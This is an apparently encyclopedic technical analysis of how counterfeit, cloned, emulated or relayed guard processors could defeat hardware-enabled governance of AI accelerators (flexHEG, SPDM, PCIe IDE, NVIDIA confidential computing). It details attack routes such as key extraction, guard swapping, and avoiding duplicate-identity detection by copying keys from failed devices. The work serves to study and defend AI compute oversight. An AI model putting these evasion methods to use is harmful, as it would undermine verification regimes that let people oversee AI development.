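# Counterfeit, cloned and emulated guard processors on AI accelerators

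## What a guard processor does and how a false one could replace it

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-center GPU, that does most of the computation for training and running AI models. A guard processor is a separate security processor that sits on an accelerator's data path and enforces rules on how the accelerator is used. The rules might cap the computation in one training run, limit how many accelerators work together, or require a licence that expires. Researchers have proposed such guards so that companies and states could prove they are keeping to agreements on AI without showing inspectors their code and data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out one detailed proposal, known as flexHEG, and calls the guard a "guarantee processor".

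A false guard is any device or program that an accelerator accepts as its guard processor but that does not enforce the rules. An owner who installed one could use the accelerator without restriction. Whether an attacker could make one depends mostly on secret keys: who creates them, where they are stored, how someone might copy them, and what the makers can do once a copy is in circulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the field, rates this kind of hardware verification as still needing research before it could withstand a determined adversary. Most of the evidence about false guards must therefore come from older systems with the same structure.

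### The accelerator, its links and the guard

Developers train large AI models on many accelerators at once. Meta used 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and those chips had to exchange intermediate results throughout the run. An H100 moves about 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between nearby GPUs, and about 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the general-purpose connection that leads to the rest of the data center. These figures come from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the engineering part of the flexHEG reports. An accelerator receives all its data and instructions through its links, so whoever controls those links can control what the chip does.

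Petrie and Aarne put the guard on this path, as the only way in, and call a component in that position an "Interlock". Its designers don't have to understand or trust the accelerator's internals. But a guard that handles every byte has to be fast. They roughly estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of 3% of the chip's computing power. They also allow for a lighter version, in which the guard only controls separate hardware that does the encrypting.

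The lighter version uses link encryption. Hardware at the sending end scrambles the data with a session key, a temporary secret key, and hardware at the receiving end unscrambles it with the same key. The guard supplies the key once it has checked that the planned use follows the rules. The key expires after a set time, and traffic stops unless the guard supplies another. A 256-bit session key is only 32 bytes long, so a small chip can control hundreds of gigabytes of traffic a second by supplying or withholding it.

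A false guard is useful only if the accelerator refuses unencrypted links. If the accelerator could fall back on them, the owner would simply remove the guard. Logic inside the accelerator, out of the owner's reach, must therefore keep a link shut until a valid key arrives. An attacker could target that logic directly. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes to make this difficult by scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, so that disabling them would take thousands of high-precision edits on every chip. That design still relies on somebody managing the authorization keys securely. Making the accelerator harder to alter also gives an attacker more reason to leave it unaltered and feed it keys from a false guard.

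Davidad, one of the proposal's originators, points out in the talk *flexHEG* that a future accelerator could carry the guard on the same piece of silicon. That would leave no exposed wire at which to substitute a false guard, and a thief could not divert accelerators from the factory before the guard was added. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work for such chips to displace older ones in frontier development. A guard retrofitted to existing accelerators could arrive sooner, though they concede that an attacker may find it easier to decouple. Separation also has a commercial advantage, because tightening security features inside an AI chip can mean delaying or redesigning the whole product, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes. These practical pressures favor a separate guard, even though an owner can replace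 one.

The usual defence is a secure enclosure, a casing around the accelerator and guard that reveals physical tampering or responds to it. In Petrie and colleagues' design, tampering wipes the secret information on both chips, including the key that signs the device's claims. It is unclear how far designers can rely on such casings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a hardware security expert who said that the security community had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module (a hardened device for storing keys) it had obtained. Petrie and Aarne know of current high-end modules that nobody has publicly broken, but they think nation-states can probably compromise even the best enclosures available, at a cost per device they cannot estimate. A prudent designer would therefore assume that attackers will extract some keys.

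### Keys, signatures and certificates

A session key is symmetric, meaning both ends hold the same secret. Two devices that have never communicated need a different method, public-key cryptography. Each device has a pair of keys: a secret key that should never leave the device and a public key that anyone may have. The device uses its secret key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but producing one without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

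The accelerator can test the guard by sending it a fresh random number *r*. The guard returns the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *r*), where *sk* is its secret key, and the accelerator computes Verify(*pk*, *r*, *s*) with the matching public key *pk*. Because *r* is new each time, replaying an old signature fails the check.

The test is only as good as the accelerator's grounds for thinking that *pk* belongs to a guard. Those grounds come from certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain kind of device, or to someone entitled to certify such devices. In a typical arrangement there are three levels. The root key belongs to the manufacturer or a governing body, which should keep it offline and use it rarely. The root key certifies a provisioning key, which works at the factory. The provisioning key certifies the device key, the long-lived secret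 key that identifies one guard. The accelerator carries only the root public key from birth, and works downward:

1. It uses the root public key to check the certificate of the provisioning key.
2. It uses the provisioning public key to check the certificate of the guard's device key.
3. It uses the guard's public key to check the signature on the fresh random number.

An accelerator can thus recognize a guard made years after the accelerator itself. The same arrangement lets anyone who obtains a secret key in the chain produce everything below that key.

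Many ordinary computers already work this way, using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip whose manufacturer supplies a certificate for its public key. Parno observed in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* that this certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, but not which one. In attestation, the TPM signs a statement of the software that the computer has loaded, together with a fresh random number from whoever requests the statement. In mutual attestation, two devices each check the other's statement.

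Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on hardware supply chains, describes the common practice of key injection, in which an outside party generates a chip's secret key and writes it into the chip. That party can keep a copy of the key, which may leave no trace on the chip, unlike a malicious circuit, which is physically there to find. The chip can instead create the key itself with a built-in random number generator, preferably late in production, since as many as ten parties may handle the chip during packaging and testing. Generating the key on the chip doesn't prevent false certificates, because whoever runs the certifying service can still vouch for a key that was never in a genuine chip.

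### What the accelerator cannot observe

The accelerator can test whether the other side can use a certified key, but it cannot observe whether that side enforces policy. A genuine guard that has examined and approved a workload returns a valid certificate, a valid signature and a session key, and a false guard that approves everything returns the same three things. Only a refusal could distinguish them, but the accelerator would have to judge the workload itself to know that a refusal was due, which would make the guard unnecessary.

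Attestation, a signed statement that the guard runs the approved software, is good evidence only as long as the signing key has stayed inside genuine hardware. Anyone who obtains the key can sign the same statement for a guard that is not running that software. Mutual attestation also lets a genuine guard reject an accelerator with altered firmware, but a false guard will skip that check. McCune, Perrig and colleagues state that, more generally, even when computing devices can verify each other, this gives no reason to trust one of them more than another.

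Engineers call a component in the guard's position a "root of trust". The international standard for TPMs, as the Estonian security glossary AKIT quotes it, defines this as a component that must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". The designer still has to find a way to meet that requirement.

### Clones, counterfeits, emulators and relays

False guards differ in what the attacker has to steal, and in how far one theft goes.

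| False guard | What it is | Secret needed | Accelerators that one success opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | A device with the copied key of one genuine guard | That guard's device key | All that accept any certified guard; one, if the makers paired them |
| Counterfeit | A device with a new identity | A provisioning key | All that accept certificates from that key |
| Emulator | Software that plays the guard | A device key or a provisioning key | As many as the key allows, with no hardware to copy |
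| Relay | A go-between to a genuine guard elsewhere | None | As many as the genuine guard will answer for |

To make a clone, an attacker must extract a device key from one guard, which may be expensive. Further copies cost almost nothing, but their use is limited by the accelerators' rule for accepting a guard. Pairing binds a particular guard and accelerator by key so that each accepts only the other, which forces the attacker to repeat the extraction for every accelerator. Without pairing, one key works across a whole data center, but every clone shows the same identity. If records from different sites are combined, somebody can notice the duplicate and order the key revoked, so that accelerators stop accepting it. But Davidad wants guards to work in clusters that data can enter but not leave, so no report of a duplicate could get out. Some makers also install one batch key in many devices,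 and revoking it cuts off all of them, including those with honest owners.

Counterfeits are harder to revoke. An attacker with a stolen provisioning key can give each device its own identity, so there is no duplicate to notice, and revoking one identity leaves the others valid. The remedy is to revoke the provisioning key, but this also invalidates every genuine guard that it certified. The attacker doesn't need to open an enclosure either. An insider at the factory would be enough, or a government that pressures one, and Petrie and Aarne warn that states subject to a treaty may take part in designing and manufacturing the guards. The memo that launched the proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), requires that no technically viable bypass exist short of destroying the device, yet it leaves the security of the assembly chain out of scope.

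Which guards an emulator can impersonate depends on the key it carries, and it needs little else. Parno's analysis shows that malware with a TPM's secret key and certificate and a list of the expected software measurements can imitate the chip perfectly, even with no network connection. An emulated guard would still have to run somewhere it can receive the accelerator's messages, such as the host computer or a reprogrammed network card, but that is much easier to arrange than manufacturing chips.

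Relay attacks differ from the others because the attacker steals nothing. In what Parno named the cuckoo attack, a corrupted computer forwards the user's challenge to a genuine TPM in the attacker's possession and passes back its valid answer. *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink et al., 2017) confirms that attestation does not detect this attack and looks instead at ways to verify that the chip is nearby. Parno rejected the obvious method, timing the reply, for the TPMs of the day because they took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times.

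However, a relay may gain less against a guard processor than it seems to. If the two genuine ends derive the session key inside their authenticated exchange, the relay never learns the key and can only forward messages. The owner then benefits only if the distant guard is checking the wrong thing, such as an idle accelerator that stands in for a busy one. A guard that only releases keys is vulnerable to this substitution. A guard that inspects the traffic itself is much less vulnerable, and one that serves a single accelerator at a time limits the owner to one accelerator per genuine guard.

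### Owners who must hide and owners who need not

The attacker in most of these cases is the accelerator's owner, who has physical access to the hardware and plenty of time. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes settings where the owner is covertly adversarial, breaking the rules only if nobody will find out, from those where the owner breaks them openly.

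A company under domestic regulation that tampers with its guard processors would normally do so in secret. Petrie and Aarne expect it to tell only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and to tamper with no more devices than it could plausibly report as lost. The secret may still involve a fair number of people, as dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the changes that let its cars pass emissions tests. A state under a verification treaty might assign hundreds of specialists and would still have to hide them. Detection is therefore a large part of the defence against such owners. A duplicate identity in a log or a broken seal is a disaster for them even if the false guard works flawlessly. CNAS judges that tamper-evident chips, which show signs of interference, could be enough where inspectors can visit from time to time.

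None of this deters a state that has decided to leave a treaty openly. Petrie and Aarne imagine such a state assigning thousands of experts to the problem and, once they find a method, applying it to its entire stock. That state would care whether the false guard works, how much it costs per accelerator, and how long it lasts. Revocation is also less effective against it, because the state controls the network and can block the notice. Revocation then works only if the accelerator itself shuts its links when no fresh notice arrives, since a false guard won't shut them.

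The number of devices an attacker must compromise matters more here than in most computer security. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing a model's weights may require compromising a single device, while escaping a licensing scheme may require compromising thousands or millions. Rule-makers can therefore tolerate an expensive key extraction that frees one accelerator, but the same extraction would ruin the scheme if the key worked on every accelerator. The problem is harder with weapons, because each unit matters and its owner has no reason to hide tampering once fighting starts. Petrie and colleagues consider putting guarded chips in military systems such as drones, and call ensuring that nobody can swap the chip out in a conflict "a very difficult problem".

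## The flexHEG proposal and where a false guard could enter it

A flexHEG enclosure holds one or more accelerators and their guard. Petrie and Aarne consider several places for the guard, including the accelerator's own silicon and its memory. For an early version they favor the network interface controller (NIC), the component that connects accelerators to the data center's wider network. Current NICs contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and they carry up to 800 gigabits a second. They are also replaceable, and Amazon fits its own to racks of NVIDIA accelerators.

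An owner who got inside the enclosure could use the same convenience to put an ordinary NIC back, and one swap might leave many accelerators unguarded. Petrie and Aarne expect large enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy than small ones, but note that an attacker who disables one gets everything inside it. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators that exchange data over NVLink without going through a NIC. A NIC guard at the edge of such a rack could monitor only the data that crosses the boundary, unless it also read the accelerators' memory directly.

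An Interlock treats the accelerator as a black box, so the accelerator's manufacturer has to disclose little and engineers can adapt the guard to a new chip quickly. But an unmodified accelerator will also work with whatever component someone connects in the guard's place.

### Guards that encrypt and guards that supply keys

The owner controls the cables outside the enclosure, so the traffic on them needs to be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne would like the guard itself to encrypt it, ideally at 800 or 1,600 gigabits a second, using AES-GCM, a standard cipher that hides data and reveals any change to it. In the lighter version, where the guard only supplies keys, the accelerator's own hardware could do the encryption, since an H100 can already encrypt its PCIe traffic.

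An encrypting guard receives unencrypted data from the accelerator over a short connection inside the enclosure. If an owner replaces that guard, the accelerator has no way to check the replacement and keeps sending it unencrypted data. The replacement needs a secret key only if it has to communicate with genuine guards elsewhere.

A guard that only supplies keys depends on the accelerator's encryption hardware to load them. The accelerator's maker could naturally add a test of the guard's identity at that step. Without such a test, this type of guard is the easier one to imitate, because a false guard doesn't need fast hardware. It is also weaker at enforcement, since it can't inspect what the accelerators send unless the designer also lets it read the data.

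### How guards form an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne describe a seven-step protocol that a group of guards uses to agree on session keys before a workload starts. A node here is one or more accelerators and their guard.

1. Someone, presumably the operator, declares which nodes may send data to which others, with a unique ID for each device.
2. Each guard works out from this declaration which nodes it has to send to.
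3. Each guard looks up the public keys of those nodes, either by asking an outside authority or by consulting a table that it stores.
4. Each guard generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. Each guard encrypts its session key with the public key of every approved recipient and sends out the results.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys that it receives, using its own secret device key. It may also check that it has approval to communicate with the senders.
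7. Each recipient loads the approved session keys into the hardware that decrypts its incoming data.

If the guard queries an authority in step 3, the reply contains the public keys and a certificate of approval, possibly with limits on bandwidth or time. The authority learns the layout of every cluster that uses it from these queries. If the guard uses a stored table instead, nobody outside has to know the layout. The accelerator's manufacturer would normally supply the table, as NVIDIA already does for customers who check their devices offline. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the production of guards publish its own table, so that anyone can compare the tables.

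The seven steps do not include a signature by the sender on its session key, which a real implementation would need. Because public keys are not secret, a device with no credentials could encrypt its own session key for some guard B and label it as coming from guard A. The optional check in step 6 might not stop this, because the device could show a copy of A's genuine approval. Petrie and Aarne list authenticated communication among their design goals, so the omission is probably a gap in the sketch rather than a deliberate choice. The impostor could send false data to B but could not read B's replies, since B encrypts its own session key for the real A.

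### One clone among three guards

An attacker needs a device key to read the replies. Suppose nodes A, B and C each send data to the other two, and the guards at A and B are genuine, but the guard at C is a clone with a key copied from a real guard. A and B find C's public key in the usual way and encrypt their session keys with it, and the clone decrypts both.

| Session key | Guards that hold it | What the clone can do with it |
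|---|---|---|
| A's | A, B and the clone | Read everything A sends, including to B; send B false data in A's name |
| B's | A, B and the clone | Read everything B sends, including to A; send A false data in B's name |
| C's | A, B and the clone | Send A and B whatever the owner likes in C's name |

The clone can read the traffic between A and B, which was never meant for C, because each guard uses a single session key for all its recipients. The clone also needs access to the cable, which the data center's owner has. Petrie and Aarne chose this design because AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators, and they acknowledge that one compromised node can then imitate the nodes that send to it or read their traffic. The damage depends on which nodes send to which. If A sent only to B, B only to C and C only to A, the clone would receive B's session key but nothing from A, and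 it could not impersonate B to another node because no other node would receive data from B.

A separate key for each sender and receiver would confine the clone to data addressed to C, but it would require more keys and more encryption. Three nodes that all send to one another would need six keys instead of three, and 16,000 nodes would need about 256 million. Petrie and Aarne propose a partial remedy with less overhead, in which each guard occasionally uses its device key to sign a digest of what it has sent. The clone has no copy of A's device key, so B would eventually discover data that A never sent, though the signatures would not stop the clone from reading data.

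A cloned guard could still make false statements about its own node. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for limiting the computation behind a model, each guard keeps a log of how much every accelerator has contributed and attaches the log to its outgoing data. When a guard receives a log, it adds any new entries to its own and keeps the higher figure if two entries for the same accelerator differ. Suppose accelerators A, B and C have performed 3, 2 and 4 units of computation, and the rules stop a run at 6. Honest logs would add up to 9, and the run would stop. If C's guard is a clone that reports zero, the guards on A and B calculate a total of 5 and the run continues. The clone cannot lower the entries for A and B once they are in the logs, because the other guards keep the higher figure.

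An owner could also use the clone as a bridge that decrypts what A and B send, passes the data to any number of undeclared accelerators, and returns their results as C's work. Petrie and Aarne expect attacks that use bridge devices to join supposedly separate clusters. The speed of C's link and any bandwidth limit that A and B enforce would restrict how much a bridge could achieve.

### When all the guards are false

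The genuine guards at A and B still enforce the rules on their own accelerators, and they would reject a partner whose public key they could not find. An attacker who replaces only some of the guards in a cluster therefore has to steal credentials. If the owner replaces the guards at A and B too, the three false guards can agree on session keys without contacting an authority or consulting a table, or they can leave the links unencrypted. They may not even need copied device keys, because no genuine guard is left to check them.

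An accelerator that rejects false guards or an enclosure that prevents the swap could still stop this attacker. The flexHEG reports cover the enclosure at length but the accelerator only briefly. In the overview by Petrie and colleagues, guards authenticate data sent from one flexHEG device to another, and the cluster protocol also works between guards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds factory oversight, a chip registry and data center inspections. None of these designs has the accelerator authenticate its own guard.

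The closest idea is one that Petrie and Aarne mention for existing accelerators. Manufacturers could change the firmware so that the chip stops working unless the manufacturer or a regulator occasionally authorizes it. The accelerator would check who issued the authorization, not what is connected to it, so a false guard could pass on a valid authorization and ignore every other rule.

SPDM, an industry standard for two chips to authenticate each other, already has messages an accelerator could use to check its guard. It would be harder to get the accelerator's manufacturer to build in the check, and the black-box approach was attractive because it required so little work from manufacturers.

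Without that check, the enclosure is the only defence against a false guard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the single enclosed guard with designs that scatter security blocks across the accelerator, and describes the enclosed guard as easier to harden but a single point of failure. This seems right for false guards, because if the enclosure fails without destroying the accelerator, nothing else in the flexHEG protocols would stop an owner who replaces every guard in a cluster.

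### Noticing two devices with one identity

An owner who mixes clones with genuine guards runs a different risk, which is that someone will notice a duplicate identity. Petrie and Aarne do not discuss this risk, but the two ways of looking up keys in their protocol would expose duplicates under different conditions.

| Where the original is while the clone is in use | Guards ask an authority | Guards use a stored table |
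|---|---|---|
| In the same cluster | The declaration contains one ID twice | The declaration contains one ID twice |
| In another cluster | The authority can see the ID in two approvals | Nobody sees it until someone compares the clusters' logs |
| Switched off, destroyed or reported lost | No duplicate appears | No duplicate appears |
| Anywhere, with only false guards around the clone | No request reaches the authority | No genuine guard consults its table |

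To catch duplicates, an authority would have to record its approvals and know when each workload ended, since a guard may legitimately move from one cluster to another. It would not depend on the clone to report itself, because when A and B ask for C's public key, their requests show that a device with C's identity is in their cluster.

A stored table contains one entry for C, and both the original and the clone match it. Only records spread across different guards and sites could tell them apart. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guards could log which devices they have sent data to, and Aarne and Petrie propose that guards record when they were switched on and off. An inspector with logs from two sites could find that the same identity was active at both simultaneously, though perhaps not until months later. The clone's own logs would presumably be false, so the evidence would have to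 come from genuine guards that had communicated with it.

Location checks might also help detect cloned guards. Petrie and colleagues describe estimating a device's position from how quickly it exchanges messages with a trusted landmark, and they warn that the method is only as trustworthy as the protection of the device's identity key. If landmarks record which device they measured, their records would show the same identity in two countries. In a more private version, the device measures its own distance without identifying itself to the landmark, so no record of the duplicate exists.

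A careful attacker would avoid all this by copying the key of a guard that will never be used again. A device that has officially failed would be ideal, which is another reason for Aarne and Petrie's proposal that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The makers should also withdraw the device's identity then. An authority can do this immediately by no longer giving out the public key, but guards with stored tables of keys would accept the old key until their next update. The reports mention compulsory updates around every three months.

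### Stolen authorization keys and diverted chips

Petrie and Aarne's threat model lists six kinds of attack on a flexHEG system. One is an attack on the infrastructure that authorizes flexHEG devices, such as the theft of authorization keys. They give it a single line and do not say which keys they mean or what a theft would lead to.

The keys that sign firmware updates may be the most damaging to lose. An attacker who had them could load permissive software into genuine guards. Each one would become a false guard while keeping its own enclosure, device key and identity, so no duplicate would appear. Its attestation would reveal the change only to someone who knew which software versions to expect. Petrie and Aarne propose that a guard accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. They present this mainly as a way to stop one state from imposing rules on the others,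 but it also defends against key theft. Under a four-of-six rule, a thief would need keys from four organizations.

The lookup in step 3 also defends against counterfeits. Guards that look up each partner individually would find no entry for a counterfeit, so an attacker with a stolen provisioning key would also have to alter the tables or corrupt the authority. If several rival states publish tables, an extra entry in one of them should be easy to spot. The lookup protects only the guards, however, and not an accelerator that never consults a table.

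An attacker might also obtain accelerators before anyone has fitted a guard. Petrie and Aarne say that guards separate from the accelerator's silicon may require extra supply-chain security, but they do not estimate how much. A diverted accelerator is a more serious loss than a stolen guard if the accelerator works without one, because its new owner does not need to open an enclosure or forge credentials.

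For this stage, Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of rival states watch the factories, that chips travel in tamper-evident packaging, and that customers receive devices at random so that nobody can arrange to buy a bad batch. Testers would also take apart a sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a batch contains *n* compromised devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/1000)^*n*, which is 63% for 1,000 compromised devices and about 10% for 100.

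This sampling is meant to catch flaws that someone has introduced on the official production line. It would miss clones and counterfeits made elsewhere, and accelerators that left the line early. For those, Aarne and Petrie rely on the registry, random inspections and intelligence agencies. They worry that a government could let some of its chips "go missing" and plausibly deny having taken them, as long as some chips really do get lost.

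### Keys that depend on the enclosure

An attacker needs the key of a genuine guard to clone it, and Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that would make this key difficult to copy. The enclosure uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a secret from small physical irregularities that differ from one object to the next. Chips often use irregularities in their memory cells, but this PUF would use those in the enclosure's wall, such as the electrical properties of a conductive mesh inside the wall. The guard would measure the mesh and compute its device key from the result.

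While the device is off, its memory contains no key for a scanner to find. Drilling through the wall changes the mesh, so the next measurement produces a different result and the guard can no longer sign as itself. Moving the guard to another enclosure has the same effect. Unlike sensors that must run constantly to detect intrusion, the wall needs no battery to provide this protection.

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that deriving the key may take seconds, while an attack on a running device could finish sooner, so they would add sensors that respond in milliseconds. While the guard is using the key, the key also passes along wires and sits in registers, where an attacker with laboratory equipment might read it. A PUF that can produce many keys reduces the exposure of each one, but data encrypted under a particular key needs that same key every time. Their best answer is to arrange the parts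 so that nobody can reach the sensitive wires without first breaking through the mesh.

Losing the device key disables the guard's signature, but the accelerator beside it may be unharmed. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the enclosure's key to encrypt something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware or tuning data. This would tie the accelerator to its enclosure without the two chips having to exchange messages. But they point out that a sophisticated attacker who obtained the firmware once could unlock every device, and that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

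Another option in the flexHEG proposal is to destroy the accelerator when sensors detect an intrusion. Capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the chip could be added to existing designs. Large numbers of tiny one-way switches inside the chip would destroy it more thoroughly, but the manufacturer would have to design them in. Destruction protects against false guards more completely than any key can, because the owner has no working accelerator to connect one to. However, a false alarm would also destroy an expensive chip.

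A PUF does nothing against counterfeits, which depend on a false certificate or table entry that the enclosure has no part in issuing.

### A working gate that shares a key with its authority

No one has built a complete flexHEG system, but a much smaller prototype puts a guard in the same position. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate between a processor and a small AI accelerator on a single reconfigurable chip. Normally, the processor's software starts a job by writing a series of settings into the accelerator, which runs whatever settings it receives. With the gate in place, an authority on another circuit board approves each job by encrypting all twelve settings together with a sequence number. The gate decrypts the job, checks that nobody has altered it and that its number is higher than any it has accepted before, and only then passes the settings to the accelerator.

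In tests with a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. A formal proof covers the job-release logic for every possible input. The gate adds about ten microseconds to the start of a job and occupies about 7% of the chip's logic cells. So a compact guard can enforce a simple rule very reliably, at least against hostile software. Physical attacks were outside the study's scope.

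As in the flexHEG designs, the accelerator in this prototype is unmodified and does not authenticate the gate. The gate is secure because the wiring gives the processor no other route to the accelerator's settings. Since the chip is reconfigurable, a false guard would be a different configuration that connects the processor directly to the accelerator. El-Hadedy assumes that untrusted software cannot load such a configuration, and the prototype relies on the surrounding platform to prevent it.

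The gate and the authority share one 128-bit secret, which is used both to seal jobs and to open them. Anyone who copied it from the gate could write approvals that the genuine gate would obey. A key copied from a flexHEG guard would not allow this, because the guard can check an authority's signature but cannot produce one. However, the flexHEG device key identifies a guard for as long as it is in service, while the gate receives a new secret at every trusted restart. After a restart, a stolen copy of the old secret no longer works, nor do any old jobs that an attacker has kept.

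Frequent renewal moves the problem to delivery, because each new secret has to reach the right gate and the gate has no long-lived device key to prove that it is genuine. In the prototype, a setup program loads the secret, locks it in place and reports to the authority, which relies on that report. If the setup program were false, the authority would keep sealing jobs for a gate that might not exist.

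## SPDM and PCIe link encryption, the standard way for two chips to authenticate

The authority in El-Hadedy's prototype cannot check whether the gate is genuine. Chip makers already have a standard for this kind of check, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). DMTF, an industry association for computer management standards, published version 1.4 as *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), with contributions from engineers at NVIDIA, Intel, AMD, Google and many other companies. SPDM became an international standard in February 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

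SPDM usually runs between a computer's main processor and an attached device, such as a network card or a GPU. The side that opens the connection is the requester, and the other side is the responder. By default, only the requester checks whether the other side is genuine. If a guard processor opened a connection to an accelerator this way, the accelerator would not check the guard.

### From the first message to the link keys

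A full session that ends with an encrypted link goes through seven stages.

1. The requester asks which versions, security features and cryptographic algorithms the responder supports, and the two settle on a common set.
2. The requester fetches the responder's certificates, which lead from a root certificate down to the responder's own public key.
3. The requester sends a fresh random number as a challenge. The responder adds a random number of its own and signs both, together with the earlier messages.
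4. The requester asks for measurements, which are usually hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the responder's firmware and settings. The responder can sign these too.
5. Each side sends a temporary public value, and both compute the same secret from the two values. The responder signs this exchange.
6. Each side uses the new secret to compute a check value over the messages so far, which confirms that both have the same secret and saw the same messages.
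7. The requester sends keys for the link's encryption hardware through the session.

The signature in stage 3 covers the earlier messages so that an attacker on the wire cannot secretly steer the two devices toward a weaker algorithm. The responder adds its own random number so that the requester cannot choose all of the data being signed. Some devices skip stages 3 and 4 because the signature in stage 5 also proves the responder's identity.

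The classic method for stage 5 is the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Both sides know a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The requester picks a secret *a* and sends *A* = *g^a* mod *p*, and the responder picks a secret *b* and sends *B* = *g^b* mod *p*. The requester computes *B^a* mod *p*, and the responder computes *A^b* mod *p*. Both results equal *g^(ab)* mod *p*, which an eavesdropper who sees only *A* and *B* cannot feasibly compute. The exchange by itself does not establish who sent *B*, so the responder signs a transcript that contains both values. An attacker who replaced *B* would need a new signature made with the responder's secret signing key.

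Stage 7 belongs to a separate standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which the PCI-SIG industry group defined for PCIe. *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)* (Makaram and Harriman, 2021) describes how IDE works on CXL, a type of connection that builds on PCIe. An agent authenticates the device over SPDM and uses the resulting session to deliver the link keys in encrypted form. Once both ends of the link hold matching keys, hardware at each end encrypts the traffic with 256-bit AES-GCM and adds a 96-bit code that reveals changes. On the part of CXL that follows PCIe, packet headers stay readable, but the code also covers them. The agent can keep the session open and replace the keys from time to time without losing data.

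IDE's designers had attackers with physical access in mind. Makaram and Harriman list as threats interposers (devices spliced into the link to read, alter or replay traffic) and the swapping of a trusted device for an untrusted one. But they include the agent that sets up the session among the components that everyone has to trust, and in the lighter flexHEG design, the guard would be this agent. IDE can't protect a link against whoever delivers its keys, so it offers no protection against a false guard unless the accelerator first checks the identity of whoever is delivering them.

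### Reversing the check

SPDM has an optional feature, mutual authentication, that lets the accelerator verify the guard too. If the guard is the requester, the accelerator can set a flag in its key-exchange reply to require the guard's credentials. It then requests the guard's certificates, wrapping these requests inside SPDM replies because a responder cannot normally start a request. The guard then signs the transcript of the whole exchange, and the accelerator checks the signature. If the accelerator already has the guard's certificates, it does not need to request them.

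DMTF describes this as a reversal of roles, but the two directions are not quite equal. While the accelerator is collecting the guard's credentials, the protocol allows only messages about certificates, so the accelerator can identify the guard but not necessarily the software running on it.

One solution is for the guard to issue itself a certificate. Its permanent device key signs a certificate for another key, which the guard can derive partly from a measurement of its current firmware. This certificate can also identify the firmware, so a single chain identifies both the device and its software to the accelerator. Alternatively, the accelerator can open a second connection as the requester and fetch the guard's measurements directly.

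Neither solution works unless the accelerator's maker decides to use it. SPDM provides the information for a security policy but leaves the policy to the implementer, so a maker could sell a fully compliant accelerator that never requests a guard's certificate.

SPDM also has a pre-shared-key mode, which needs no certificates. The makers put the same secret into both devices, preferably in a secure factory, and each device proves it has the secret by using it to compute a check value. This mode suits simple chips that cannot do public-key cryptography. A responder doesn't have to store a separate secret for every partner, because it can derive each one from a single built-in secret and a label that the requester sends. If only one guard and one accelerator share a secret, the two are paired.

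The drawback is that a thief can copy the secret from either chip, or from the factory's records if it kept any. One variant supports responders that cannot generate random numbers, but DMTF warns that an attacker could open a session with such a responder by replaying recorded messages. The attacker would not learn any secrets. But if the responder were an accelerator, replaying an old approval might be enough to reopen a link, so an accelerator should always contribute a random number.

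Stored public keys seem better suited to pairing a guard with an accelerator. SPDM lets a maker load one device's public key into the other in a trusted environment, after which the devices can authenticate without certificates. A thief could not impersonate a guard using the public key stored in the accelerator, or even the factory's whole list of public keys.

### What NVIDIA's accelerators check

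NVIDIA's data-center GPUs already use SPDM in the default direction. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues) traces the process on an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, using monitoring code added to NVIDIA's driver. The driver, which runs in a protected virtual machine on the CPU, is the requester, and a small processor inside the GPU is the responder. The two agree on one secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.

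Verification software on the CPU side then checks a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA's root. It uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of them, and it compares the GPU's measurements with reference values from another NVIDIA service. The GPU verifies NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware it loads. Gu and colleagues do not describe the GPU checking who is running the driver.

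This makes sense because NVIDIA designed the feature, known as confidential computing, to protect a customer's data from the company that operates the data center, and the GPU has no reason to turn any customer away. The feature is also optional. An H100 works normally with it switched off, so an owner who wanted to use one without a guard would not need a false guard.

Hopper encrypts data using software on the CPU and engines inside the GPU rather than IDE, and the two chips exchange the encrypted data through a shared, unprotected area of memory. Gu and colleagues found that the contents of commands to the GPU's control processor were encrypted but most of the accompanying metadata was not. Someone in control of the host computer could change the metadata to reorder, repeat or omit commands, so a guard that controlled only the session keys would not control everything that crossed the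 link.

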